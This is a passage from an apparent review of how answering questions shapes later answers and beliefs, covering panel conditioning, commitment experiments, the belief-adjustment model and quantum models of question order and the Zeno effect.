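| Experiment | Gain from five statements, out of 14 | Gain on the carbon-tax scale, out of 5 |
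|---|---|---|
| Downing and colleagues, speaking alone | 1.10 | 0.39 |
| Brauer and colleagues, scheduled pairs | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Brauer and colleagues, freer discussion | 1.45 | 0.52 |

All of these effects occurred within a single session. Downing and colleagues expected the effect to fade with time but did not measure how fast.

### The scale-use objection

People who repeat an opinion may give it a more extreme rating even if the opinion itself hasn't become more extreme. Suppose a woman mildly supports a carbon tax and, after saying so five times in an afternoon, is quite certain that she supports it. On a scale from "oppose" to "support", 9 could mean either strong support or certainty, so she may circle 9 where she would earlier have circled 7, even though she likes the tax no more than before.

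Repetition may have changed how people answered in these experiments rather than what they believed. Downing and colleagues favoured an explanation based on practice: people who have repeatedly answered "good" have rehearsed a word that belongs at the end of a scale, so when they are given a scale, they answer near the end. They supported this with a test that didn't involve opinions, in which students saw Chinese characters in shades between red and blue and named the colour each time. When the students later recalled the colours, they gave more extreme ratings to the characters they had seen more often. Spoken answers also became slightly more extreme with repetition, but they became shorter too, so people may simply have dropped their qualifications. Someone who has already explained twice that she supports the tax but worries about rural drivers may just say "I'm for it" the third time.

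Fazio raised a related objection, that a choice between "good" and "bad" forces neutral people to pick a side, which they may then stick to. He cited evidence that repetition made only neutral attitudes more extreme. But the effect also appeared when students could say aloud that they had no strong feeling. Norris adds that neutral attitudes have the most room to move, since on a 9-point scale a 5 can become four points more extreme and an 8 only one.

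The objection applies less easily to the experiment with related and unrelated issues. Students in both conditions had equal practice with the scale, yet only those with related issues became more extreme. Confidence could still be responsible if thinking about one issue makes people feel surer about a related one.

Norris tested the objection with coloured characters because their true colour is known. In the first experiment, 611 students saw each character three, five or eight times and clicked "red" or "blue" each time. They then recalled its colour on a 9-point scale and rated their confidence. The extremity of their colour ratings rose from 2.37 to 2.46 to 2.54 out of 4, and their confidence rose from 5.90 to 6.20 to 6.45 out of 9. If students were using the colour scale to express confidence, a separate confidence question right after each colour rating should have made them stop.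 Adding this question made no significant difference, although students used to long questionnaires may not have realised that they should express their confidence only there.

In the second experiment, 293 students answered either on the numbered scale or on a row of nine actual shades:

| Times the students saw a character | Extremity on the numbered scale | Extremity on the row of shades |
|---|---|---|
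| 3 | 2.53 | 2.66 |
| 5 | 2.59 | 2.61 |
| 8 | 2.65 | 2.62 |

When students chose from real shades, more repetition still raised their confidence but did not make their answers more extreme. This partly supports the objection. However, students on both scales remembered the colours as more extreme than they were (the true average was 2.31), and Norris suggests that their memories may already have changed within the first three viewings. The experiment cannot test this because nobody saw a character only once. Alternatively, people may remember purples as redder or bluer than they were, regardless of how often they see them.

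Norris concludes that misread scales and real changes in judgement probably both contribute. The question is still open for opinions, because a political attitude, unlike a shade, has no true value to compare the answers with. Norris proposes using a scale of faces running from a frown to a smile, which people would be less likely to mistake for a scale of confidence.

### When there was no opinion to begin with

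All of this assumes that people have an opinion before anyone asks for it. Judd and colleagues distinguish retrieving a stored evaluation from putting an answer together from whatever relevant information comes to mind. Someone who has never thought about a carbon tax has to put an answer together. She might recall that petrol is expensive and that her brother drives for a living, and answer 4.

In 1988 Jack Feldman and John Lynch argued that this answer can become the opinion. If she gets a related question soon afterwards, she will easily recall her 4 and base her new answer on it, unless something else that comes to mind seems a better guide. Feldman and Lynch called the result self-generated validity. Views on the tax may predict the intention to vote for it because the first question created the view and the respondent then worked out her intention from it. A researcher who finds this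 correlation may therefore be wrong to take it as evidence that both questions measure something real.

Self-generated validity doesn't require people to want to look consistent, or their answers to become more extreme. Someone who answers 4 could keep answering 4 for years. It also implies that the first question matters more than the next five, and that it matters most on unfamiliar topics, where people have little besides their earlier answer to go on. Downing and colleagues likewise thought that their colour experiment applied best to people who had no attitude beforehand. But their opinion experiments used issues such as abortion and capital punishment, on which most students presumably already had a view. On average, 94 per cent of a student's answers about an issue fell on the same side.

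### Repeated questions in panel surveys

Panel surveys ask their questions months apart, so people have time to learn about and discuss a topic as well as rehearse their opinions. Someone who could not say much about carbon taxes in March may read an article about them in April and mention it to a friend. The theory that survey questions prompt this is called the cognitive stimulus hypothesis. Pennay and colleagues tested it in Australia, and *Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025) applies it to attitudes in panel data. In *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, Warren and Halpern-Manners (2012) warn that researchers who ignore conditioning may misjudge whether people changed, by how much, and which people did.

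The usual test compares experienced members with a refreshment sample, a group of new recruits who join the panel later. Both groups answer in the same month, so events in the news affect both. But the experienced group has lost the people who dropped out. Suppose a panel starts with 500 people who follow politics, whose average extremity on the carbon tax is 3, and 500 who don't, whose average is 1. The overall average is 2. Two years later, nobody has changed their mind, but only 400 of the first group and 200 of the second remain, so the average is (400 × 3 + 200 × 1)/600 = 2.33. A refreshment sample recruited in the same way as the original panel would average 2. Experienced members would then seem more extreme by 0.33, nearly as much as after five spoken statements in the laboratory.

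Researchers can adjust for characteristics linked to dropping out. NORC, which runs the American panel AmeriSpeak, does this when it compares newer and longer-serving members on subjects such as climate change and gun control. But interest in politics is harder to record than age. A better method is to wait to see which new recruits stay, and compare only those with the experienced members. In the example, both groups would then average 2.33, provided that people drop out of each cohort for the same reasons. Randomly assigning the early questions avoids the problem more directly, as long as the questions don't cause people to drop out.

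#### Attitudes, knowledge and reporting habits

Most comparisons find that repeated questioning changes attitudes little. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) combined three methods, including an experiment in 2019 and 2020. It found that long-serving panel members were no more likely than new ones to identify with a major party, which suggests that years of political questions had not made them more partisan. It did find a very slight rise in voter registration, an effect on behaviour consistent with the question-behaviour experiments. Pennay and colleagues' Australian results also gave little support to the cognitive stimulus hypothesis. The researchers suggest that growing attachment to the panel could explain the small shift towards socially desirable answers.

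Repeated questioning seems to affect knowledge more easily than opinions. In *Relating Question Type to Panel Conditioning*, only the knowledge questions showed conditioning. People who are embarrassed not to know an answer can look it up, and may remember it when the question is repeated, without having to change their view of anything.

Members also learn how questionnaires work. For example, they may discover that answering "no" to one question spares them several others. *Panel Conditioning in a Probability-based Longitudinal Study* (2024) compared three cohorts of the German GESIS Panel using two refreshment samples. The most experienced members were more likely to refuse sensitive questions and to rush. Rushing differed the most, by 6.0 percentage points between members with high and low experience. Some other signs of quality improved. Such habits can distort a measured attitude even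 when the attitude itself hasn't changed, for instance if hurried members pick the first acceptable option.

### More stable or more extreme

Repetition could affect how stable an opinion is without affecting how extreme it is, or the reverse. A panel member who answers 6, 8, 6 and 8 and later settles on 7 has become more stable but no more extreme. If she answers 6, 7, 8 and then 9, her opinion has become more extreme, but her answers have not been stable.

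More extreme opinions and more consistent answers are also easy to confuse in the data, because random variation inflates the usual measure of extremity. Suppose people are neutral on the carbon tax, but their answers vary around 5 with a standard deviation of σ. If the variation follows a normal curve, their average distance from the middle is about 0.8σ, so with σ = 2 they appear to have an extremity of 1.6. If practice at answering halves σ, the figure falls to 0.8, and they seem to have become more moderate although their position is unchanged. A panel could therefore include some people whose opinions have become more extreme and others who only answer more consistently, with no change in average extremity.

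Researchers can separate extremity from stability by averaging each person's answers over several waves, which removes much of the random variation, and then measuring how far that average is from the middle of the scale. They can report the scatter around the average separately. A greater distance would suggest more extreme answers, and less scatter would suggest more stable ones.

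## Commitment to an earlier answer in people

Someone who has stated an opinion may be slower to give it up when evidence against it arrives. Psychologists call this commitment. A single answer could be enough to produce it, even if the answer never becomes more extreme. Suppose the panel member tells the survey company that she supports a carbon tax and then reads a critical report. If she is committed to her answer, the report will change her opinion less than if nobody had asked her.

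The classic experiments on commitment tested whether people give in to a group or agree to a request, and people can do either without changing their beliefs. Later experiments test more directly whether giving an answer changes what people believe, because they ask for a judgement when people have seen only half of the evidence.

### Holding out against a group

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the early 1950s, people said which of three lines matched a fourth in length, after hearing several accomplices of the experimenter agree on a plainly wrong answer. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) used this task to test whether people give in less often if they first write down their own judgement. Some students sat with three accomplices, while others sat behind partitions and saw lights on a panel, which they took to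 be other students' answers. Each student judged 36 sets of lines, and the answers they heard or saw were wrong for 24 of them. The table gives the average number of times students went along with the wrong answer.

| What students did with their first judgement | Face to face | Behind partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Did not write it down | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Wrote it on an erasable pad and wiped it off each time | not tested | 3.90 |
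| Wrote it on an unsigned sheet and threw the sheet away | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Wrote it on a signed sheet and handed it in | 2.52 | 1.38 |

Writing on paper cut these errors by roughly two-thirds to three-quarters, and signing the sheet made no reliable difference. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students with unsigned sheets still felt that others could see what they had written. The erasable pad is therefore better evidence of private commitment, since only the student would know what had been on it. The pad cut errors by about a third, but there were only 11 students in that condition and 13 in the comparison group, and the difference was significant at the 5 per cent level on a one-tailed test.

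Even the pad may have done more than commit students to their first judgement. Deutsch and Gerard point out that it kept them from misremembering that judgement once they had seen the others' answers. It also made them decide before they knew what the others thought, which students without a pad may not have done.

Commitment made these students more accurate, because their own judgements were usually right and the group's were wrong. But students who gave in early also seemed more likely to give in later. Students judged half of the lines from memory, which was harder. Those who started with the memory series averaged 5.71 errors in total, and those who started with the lines in view averaged 4.12. These errors were counted from the answers students reported, so a student who agreed with the group may still have believed her own judgement.

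### Agreeing to a larger request

In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one, which they called the foot-in-the-door effect. In one experiment, the small request was a short telephone survey of Californian housewives about household soap. Three days later, Freedman and Fraser asked whether a team of men could spend two hours going through the women's cupboards and listing the products. About 53 per cent of the women who had answered the survey agreed, against 22 per cent of women who had received no earlier call.

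Later studies found smaller effects. *Sequential‐Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.17 between the first request and later compliance even under the best conditions, or a standardised difference of about 0.35. In *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) found an average difference of 0.44 (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59) across 37 results from studies with requests for help or donations. If 22 per cent of people would agree without an earlier request, effects of these sizes would raise the figure to 35 and 39 per cent. The studies were small, with 96 participants on average, so selective publication may have affected the results.

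*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes a direct replication of Freedman and Fraser's experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the small request increased compliance in Ukraine but not in Poland. By 2013 it had no significant effect in either country, and people had become less willing to comply in general.

People do not always act consistently with what they did before. In the studies that Ferguson and colleagues reviewed outside the foot-in-the-door tradition, a first good deed had almost no average effect on later good deeds. But it made later bad behaviour slightly more likely (a standardised difference of 0.25), perhaps because people felt they had earned some leeway.

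None of these results establishes that the first request changed a belief. A woman who lets strangers into her kitchen may see herself as a helpful person, or find it awkward to refuse an organisation she has already helped, without thinking any more highly of product surveys. In *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, Burger (1999) identified six processes that a first request can trigger, including self-perception, conformity and commitment, and argued that their combined effects explain when the technique works. Counting how many people say yes doesn't show which of these processes led them to agree.

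### Judging halfway through the evidence

Experiments on sequential judgement measure belief more directly. Gordon Pitz and colleagues had people estimate which of two possibilities was true as evidence came in one item at a time. Suppose one bag holds 60 per cent red balls and 40 per cent blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws balls from it, putting each one back. Red and blue balls are equally strong evidence, so a blue ball should cancel a red one. The probability of the mostly red bag is 60 per cent after one red ball and 69 per cent after two, and a blue ball should then bring it back to 60. In 1967 Pitz and colleagues found that people lowered their confidence after contrary evidence less than they raised it after equally strong supporting evidence. In 1969 Pitz called this the inertia effect and attributed it to commitment to the earlier judgements.

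People might be just as reluctant to give up an opinion they had never expressed, so inertia alone doesn't prove that stating a judgement matters. In 2015 Zohar Bronfman and colleagues compared stating a judgement with not stating one. Participants saw eight numbers, then eight more, and estimated the average of all sixteen. After the first eight, they either had to say whether the average so far was above or below 50, or just pressed the space bar. Stating a choice made their final estimates less sensitive to the second set of numbers.

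Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018), in *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence*, ran a similar experiment with moving dots. Ten people watched a cloud of dots for three-quarters of a second and, on most trials, said whether it was drifting clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference line. They then watched a second cloud and estimated the average direction of the two. Talluri and colleagues modelled the estimate as a weighted sum:

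estimate = w₁ × first evidence + w₂ × second evidence + noise

The two weights should be equal, because both clouds count equally towards the average. But w₂ was larger when the second cloud agreed with the person's choice than when it contradicted it. The same pattern appeared in a reanalysis of Bronfman's data from 21 people. Ten people is a small sample, though each made about 2,000 estimates across the experiment's conditions.

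A misperception that lasted through the trial could also make someone's choice and estimate err in the same direction, even if the choice had no effect. A model based on this idea fitted worse for nine of the ten people. Choosing "clockwise" might instead just push the final estimate clockwise by a fixed amount. This fitted the overall estimates well, and such a push may have been present too, but it could not explain why people distinguished similar directions, such as 10 and 20 degrees, better when these agreed with their choice.

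However, researchers can compare agreeing and contradicting evidence only on trials where people stated a choice. Someone who silently thought "clockwise" might favour clockwise evidence in the same way. Talluri and colleagues found that the weights depended more on what people chose than on how the first dots had moved, but this would also be true if a private impression were responsible.

The effect of stating the choice is clearer in *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* (Talluri, Urai and colleagues, 2021). Both experiments compared trials with a choice and trials with an uninformative button press. After a choice, people gave more weight to the earlier evidence and less to the later evidence, and the sum of the weights stayed about the same. Suppose the first eight numbers average 54 and the last eight average 46, so the correct answer is 50. With invented weights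 of 0.4 for the first half and 0.6 for the second, someone who only presses a button estimates 49.2. If stating a choice reverses the weights, the estimate is 50.8. Both estimates are wrong by 0.8, but in opposite directions.

Overall accuracy hardly differed between the two kinds of trial, perhaps because people who had only pressed a button favoured recent evidence, while those who had stated a choice favoured early evidence. The people whose choices most reduced the weight they gave to later evidence also tended to most favour evidence that agreed with their choice, so the two effects may share a cause.

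In *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, recordings of brain activity suggest that the selective effect arises in how the brain uses evidence after registering it. Contradicting evidence had less influence on the next judgement, but the researchers found no sign that the brain registered it less precisely. Yearsley and Pothos (2016), in *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating*, connect the way frequent judgements slow belief change with the Zeno effect in quantum physics.

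### The belief-adjustment model

Asking for a view after every item can also make people more responsive to contrary evidence. The best-known account of this is the belief-adjustment model that Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in full in 1992. People start from their current belief and adjust it for each new item:

S(k) = S(k−1) + w(k) × [s(k) − R]

S(k) is the strength of the belief after item k, from 0 to 1. The person's evaluation of the item is s(k), and R is the reference point for that evaluation. When people judge whether a claim is true, R is 0 and s(k) runs from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favour). The weight w(k) depends on the current belief:

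for evidence against: w(k) = α × S(k−1)

for evidence in favour: w(k) = β × (1 − S(k−1))

The constants α and β are a person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. A stronger belief has further to fall, so negative evidence lowers it more and positive evidence raises it less. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) calls this a contrast or surprise effect.

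Suppose a woman gives a belief of 0.5 to the claim that a carbon tax would cut emissions. She reads one report in favour, which she values at +0.6, and one against, which she values at −0.6. Let α and β both be 1. If she reads the favourable report first and gives her view after each one:

after the favourable report: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80

after the unfavourable report: 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32

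If instead she gives her view only once, after both, the model lets her combine the reports into a single evaluation before she adjusts. With a plain average, +0.6 and −0.6 make 0, and she stays at 0.5. The order matters only in the step-by-step procedure:

| Procedure | Belief after the first report | Final belief |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable report first, view after each | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Unfavourable report first, view after each | 0.20 | 0.68 |
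| One view after both reports | not asked | 0.50 |

Under probability theory, two independent reports of equal and opposite strength cancel in either order, so 0.5 is the right answer. The step-by-step answers follow whichever report came last, which psychologists call a recency effect. The model predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way. Reports of +0.6 and +0.3 raise her estimate to 0.86 in either order, although a single adjustment for their average would raise it only to 0.725.

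Experiments support the prediction about mixed evidence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports significant recency effects, which were larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value and persisted even after participants were trained for the task. But an order effect alone doesn't establish reactivity, because people may adjust their beliefs after each item they read whether or not anyone asks for their view, especially when there is too much material to keep in mind.

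#### Contrast against inertia

The model seems to contradict the inertia effect. Pitz and colleagues found that people with a favoured hypothesis revised their beliefs too little. In the example, however, the unfavourable report lowers the woman's belief by 0.48 when she has just reached 0.80, but would have lowered it by only 0.30 from 0.50.

Both tendencies fit the formula if stating a view also lowers α, the sensitivity to evidence against it. The model allows this but doesn't require it. With α = 0.5, the unfavourable report takes her from 0.80 to 0.56 instead of 0.32, so the first report now has more influence than the second. The two tendencies balance at α = 0.625, where she returns to 0.5. An interim question could then make someone more or less open to the next report, depending on how much it lowers α.

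The form of the question may affect this. The experiments by Bronfman and Talluri made people pick one of two sides, whereas tests of the belief-adjustment model often ask for a probability or a rating. Someone who says "60 per cent" can move to 50 without contradicting herself, but someone who has said "yes" may have to switch to "no". Because the experiments also differed in materials and methods of analysis, they cannot show that the form of the question explains the difference.

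### Why people might stick to an answer

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people work out their attitudes partly by observing their own behaviour. A woman who has told a survey company that she supports a carbon tax may conclude that she favours it. The theory was long the standard explanation of the foot-in-the-door effect. It implies that a more demanding first request should work better, because agreeing to it says more about the person. *Sequential‐Request Persuasive Strategies* found no such relation. It did find that the effect depended on whether the first request came with an incentive, as the theory would suggest, since people who are paid can attribute their compliance to the payment.

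*Cognitive dissonance*, which also features in explanations of the question-behaviour effect, would make contrary evidence uncomfortable once someone has taken a side. The usual test has people rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's to fall. But ratings are imprecise, and someone who gives two mugs the same rating may already prefer the blue one. She will then probably choose it and rate it higher next time, even if choosing changed nothing. In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen offered a mathematical proof that, under natural assumptions, the procedure produces a gap between the two items' ratings without any change in preferences. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* argues that the proof is wrong and that the gap is not inevitable. Chen and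 Risen's argument still shows why a study of commitment needs to include people who gave no first answer.

Another explanation is that people want to be consistent. Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for consistency*, proposed that consistency signals personal and intellectual strength. In one of their experiments, people valued consistency in others, and those others expected them to. If so, the panel member would have a reason to defend her answer in front of an interviewer, but less reason to do so when nobody will see it.

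Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, found that people who had to write down an initial estimate before receiving further information ended up with substantially less accurate beliefs. They attribute this to an internal desire for consistency, which would not need an audience. The erasable pad in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment also suggests a private effect, since behind the partitions it reduced errors a little under half as much as the signed sheet did.

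*Selective weighting* means that people may pay more attention to evidence that fits a choice they have already made. It doesn't specify a motive, and people could do it without feeling uncomfortable or caring how they look to others. This explanation suits the experiments with dots and numbers, where an interim choice has little bearing on anyone's self-image. It is less clear that it is enough to explain commitment to political opinions, which people may have many reasons to defend.

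### When relying on an earlier answer is reasonable

People forget evidence faster than the conclusions they drew from it, so an earlier answer can serve as a summary of that evidence. Suppose the woman at first thought a carbon tax was as likely to work as not. She then read a report that was four times as likely to appear if the tax works as if it doesn't, and concluded that the tax had an 80 per cent chance of working. A year later she remembers the 80 per cent but not the report. She now reads a critical report that is twice as likely to appear if the tax doesn't work as if it does. Her log-odds should fall from 1.39 to 0.69, a probability of 67 per cent. Given both reports, she is right to still think the tax works.

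In *An initial ‘snapshot’ of sensory information biases the likelihood and speed*, Turner, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge which of two flickering squares was brighter, then let them change their answer. Even the earliest evidence, from before the first answer, was associated with whether and how quickly people changed their minds. An experimenter who ignores that evidence could mistake its lasting influence for commitment to the first answer.

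The size of the revision helps to show whether the earlier answer is serving as a useful summary or causing bias. If the woman treats 80 per cent as a summary, the new report should still lower her log-odds by the full 0.69. If she only moves to 75 per cent, they fall by 0.29, which means she has used less than half of the new evidence. She can also make the opposite mistake if she remembers both the old report and her verdict on it and counts them as separate evidence, as in Judd and Brauer's model of repeated opinions.

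Experimenters can also show people the original evidence again. People then no longer need their earlier answer as a summary of that evidence, so any remaining influence of the answer would suggest commitment. Or experimenters can give one group their own earlier estimate and another group the same estimate as a reliable note from someone else. If people defend their own estimate more, the information it contains cannot be the reason.

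The selective effect in the experiments with dots and numbers looks like bias by the first of these standards. The two halves of the evidence were independent or nearly independent, so a summary of the first half was no reason to give agreeing evidence in the second half more weight than contradicting evidence. The extra weight on early evidence is harder to classify. Stating a choice may have helped people remember the first half, which would be useful to anyone who tends to forget it. But their final estimates then gave the second half too little weight, since both halves counted equally in the task.

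## Mathematical models of how one answer affects the next

An answer can also affect the answer to a different question. In September 1997 the polling company Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton, then president, was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about Al Gore, the vice-president. Half of them got the Clinton question first and half got the Gore question first. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, use the poll as their main example:

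| Share answering "yes" | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton is honest | 50% | 57% |
| Gore is honest | 68% | 60% |

The gap between the two men shrank from 18 points to 3. This is a question-order effect, a form of carry-over that researchers can detect by comparing people who got the same questions in different orders. *Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures* tested two of several possible causes with 25,640 respondents in twelve countries. One was a norm of even-handedness, which makes people treat two sides alike, and the other was contrast between the two things they judge. Mathematical models predict exact numbers without modeling such motives, so researchers can use them to compare rival accounts of how one answer affects the next.

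### Copying the previous answer

In the simplest model, people sometimes repeat themselves. With probability r, someone's second answer copies the first. Otherwise the person answers afresh, as if nobody had asked the first question. If p(A) and p(B) are the shares of people who say "yes" to each question when it comes first, then:

share saying "yes" to B when it comes second = r × p(A) + (1 − r) × p(B)

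Suppose p(A) is 0.7, p(B) is 0.4 and r is 0.3. When B comes second, its rate rises from 0.40 to 0.21 + 0.28 = 0.49. If A comes second instead, its rate falls from 0.70 to 0.61. In both cases, the second question's rate moves towards the first's by r times the gap between them.

The model fits the 1997 poll quite well. Clinton's rise of 7 points implies an r of 0.39 and Gore's fall of 8 points an r of 0.44, a difference well within sampling error. But copying can only narrow a gap, and other polls show different patterns. The gap widened when Gallup asked about the Republican politicians Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole in 1995. Among people who gave a definite answer to both questions, Gingrich's rating was 48 per cent when the question about him came first and 41 when it came second, while Dole's rose from 69 to 71. In a 1996 poll about hostility between black and white Americans, the share of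 people reporting hostility was 10 to 12 points higher on each question when it came second.

### Resetting the belief to match the answer

The projection model comes from quantum cognition, a field that uses the probability rules of quantum physics to describe human judgement. The model doesn't require quantum physics in the brain, and Inside Science reported that Zheng Wang's team doesn't claim the brain is a quantum computer.

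In a drawing of the model, a person's belief is an arrow of length 1. The answers "yes" and "no" to whether Clinton is honest are two lines at right angles, both passing through the arrow's base. If the arrow makes an angle θ with the "yes" line, the person says "yes" with probability cos²θ and "no" with probability sin²θ, which add up to 1. The Gore question has its own pair of lines, tilted relative to Clinton's, so someone who is certain about Clinton can still be undecided about Gore. When the person answers, the arrow moves to the line for that answer, and its new position determines the probabilities for the next question.

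In Wang and Busemeyer's illustration, the two pairs of lines are 45 degrees apart. The arrow starts 33 degrees from "yes" to Clinton and 12 degrees from "yes" to Gore, so the probability of a "yes" when asked first is 0.70 for Clinton and 0.96 for Gore. After any answer, the arrow lies at 45 degrees to the other question's lines, so the probability of a "yes" to the second question is 0.50 for either man, and the gap between them disappears. The drawing does not reproduce Clinton's rise in the real poll. To do that, the model needs more dimensions, so that an answer settles only part of a belief. It can then also produce the widening gap and the joint rise, which simple copying cannot produce.

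In the copying model, a person may repeat an earlier answer without changing their underlying opinion, whereas in the projection model, answering changes the opinion itself.

### Why frequent judgements should slow change

The projection model makes a striking prediction for someone who answers the same question repeatedly while evidence accumulates. Suppose a juror starts out convinced that a suspect is innocent, and the evidence turns the arrow towards "guilty" by a total angle γ. The juror gives N judgements at equal intervals. The arrow turns by γ/N in each interval, and every answer of "innocent" puts it back on the "innocent" line. The probability of answering "innocent" every time is therefore:

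P(N) = [cos²(γ/N)]^N

For a total rotation of 60 degrees:

| Judgements after the start | Rotation between judgements | Chance of "innocent" each time | Chance of "innocent" throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60° | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 30° | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 15° | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 5° | 0.99 | 0.91 |

For small angles, the chance of switching is roughly the square of the angle in radians. Doubling the number of judgements halves the angle, which cuts the risk in each interval to about a quarter. With twice as many intervals, the total risk falls by about half. As the number of judgements grows without limit, the chance that the juror ever changes sides approaches zero. Physicists call this the quantum Zeno effect, after Zeno's argument that an arrow in flight never moves. The belief-adjustment model implies the opposite for one-sided evidence like this.

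If earlier judgements had no effect on later ones, extra questions could not raise the share of people who say "innocent" every time, because those people are a subset of everyone who says "innocent" at the end. A rise is therefore evidence of reactivity, whether or not the quantum model is right.

### The murder-suspect experiments

Yearsley and Pothos (2016), in *Zeno's paradox in decision making*, tested the prediction in two identical online experiments with 450 and 581 participants. Participants read about Smith, who was accused of murdering his flatmate Dixon. Dixon had died of an overdose of sleeping pills. The prosecution claimed that Smith had slipped the pills into Dixon's drink, and the defence claimed that Dixon had taken them deliberately. Participants said whether they thought Smith was guilty or innocent and briefly justified their answer. The analysis covers only those who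 said "innocent", who made up 95 per cent of participants in the first experiment and 89 per cent in the second.

They then read twelve pieces of evidence against Smith, each weak by itself. For example, Dixon was engaged, and Smith had a previous conviction for assault. One group judged Smith again only after reading all twelve pieces. Five other groups judged him more often: after every piece, or after every two, three, four or six. Each time, participants justified their judgement and then saw a screen that reminded them of it.

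#### Correcting for imperfect judgements

People sometimes give an answer that doesn't match what they think. If this happens 3 per cent of the time, someone who never doubts Smith's innocence has only a 69 per cent chance of giving twelve "innocent" answers in a row. Yearsley and Pothos therefore added an error rate, ε, to the formula:

P(N) ≈ (1 − ε)^(N+1) × [the product of cos²(rotation) over the N intervals]

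The exponent is N + 1 because the initial answer can also be a mistake. Another small term, omitted here, covers people who come to believe Smith is guilty just before the final judgement but say "innocent" by mistake. Because of the errors, the curve rises with the first few extra judgements and then levels off or falls, instead of climbing towards 1.

Yearsley and Pothos also allowed later evidence to count for less, with this discount starting afresh after each judgement. They estimated the discount and the error rate from each group's first judgement after seeing evidence, before any interim judgement could have had an effect. The predictions for repeated judgements then had no adjustable numbers left. For comparison, they built a matched classical model with the same numbers but no reset. With Yearsley and Pothos's fitted values for the first experiment, the two models give these chances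 of saying "innocent" throughout:

| Judgements after the start | With reset | Without reset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.36 |

#### Results

In the first experiment, the share of participants who stuck to "innocent" generally rose with the number of judgements but dipped when they judged after every item, as the model with a reset predicts. In the second, the share fell with two judgements and rose with more. Yearsley and Pothos attribute the fall to the discount, which was steeper in that sample. Evidence began to lose force after about six items, so a judgement halfway through restored the force of the remaining six.

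In the first experiment, the Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model accounts for the data than another, was 340,000 in favour of the reset model. Yearsley and Pothos compared that model only with one in which judgements have no effect. The result is therefore strong evidence that the interim questions slowed people's change of mind, but much weaker evidence that they did so by the rules of quantum probability. Yearsley and Pothos also calculated the Bayes factor from how closely each model's curve fitted the group averages, and treated one data point as an outlier when they estimated the first experiment's parameters.

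Participants also had to justify each interim judgement in writing and then saw a reminder of it, which probably helped them remember it. The groups with twelve judgements were also the smallest in both analyses, with 64 and 73 people, compared with 75 and 90 in the groups with one. Some of the apparent slowing could come from losing participants, if more of them dropped out or failed the checks on their justifications when they had to write twelve, and if those people were also readier to change their minds.

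#### Memory as an alternative explanation

Yearsley and Pothos accept that a classical model with memory could produce the same results if it met two conditions. First, someone close to certainty would have to need more evidence to shift their belief than someone in doubt. Second, the remembered judgement would have to replace the earlier evidence, not just add to it, so that a person who says "innocent" after six items reads the seventh as if it were the first. Such replacement is a stronger claim than the inertia effect, in which people only underweight evidence against their current view.

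In *Quantum Zeno effect in decision-making*, Perini, Gronchi and colleagues (2023) gave 3,241 participants two clues about an imaginary person on three occasions. Participants made their judgements either in immediate succession or 30 minutes apart, and some could see their previous answers. In the quantum account, the arrow drifts away from the last answer as time passes, so longer gaps should make answers less consistent. The study found this effect only among people who could not see their earlier answers. Memory easily explains this result, since people can stay consistent with an answer they remember or can see. The quantum account could also explain it, with the extra assumption that rereading an answer resets the arrow.

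Even within quantum theory, a slowdown in belief change doesn't require a reset. Rossi (2020), in *The dynamical quantum Zeno effect in quantum decision theory*, derives the slowdown from a link that forms between a belief and the action that expresses it. The experiments therefore don't establish that a reset occurs, which Yearsley and Pothos regard as their main theoretical result.

There is other evidence that choices stabilise opinions. *Temporal oscillations in preference strength provide evidence for an open system model* reports two experiments in which people's preferences swung back and forth over time, and swung less after they had made a choice.

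### The QQ equality

The projection model also makes a prediction about people who say "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Their share should be the same in both orders, however much the separate "yes" rates change:

p(yes to A, then no to B) + p(no to A, then yes to B) = p(yes to B, then no to A) + p(no to B, then yes to A)

This is the QQ equality, short for "quantum question". In two dimensions the reason is simple. After any first answer, the arrow lies on one of that question's lines, and the chance of the opposite answer to the next question is sin² of the angle between the two "yes" lines. The angle from A to B is the same as the angle from B to A. For any number of dimensions, let P be the operation that projects the arrow onto "yes" to A, and Q the same for B. The probability of two matching answers is then the expected value, for the person's initial belief, of

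I − P − Q + PQ + QP

where I leaves the arrow as it is. Swapping P and Q leaves the expression unchanged, so the order of the questions cannot affect the probability.

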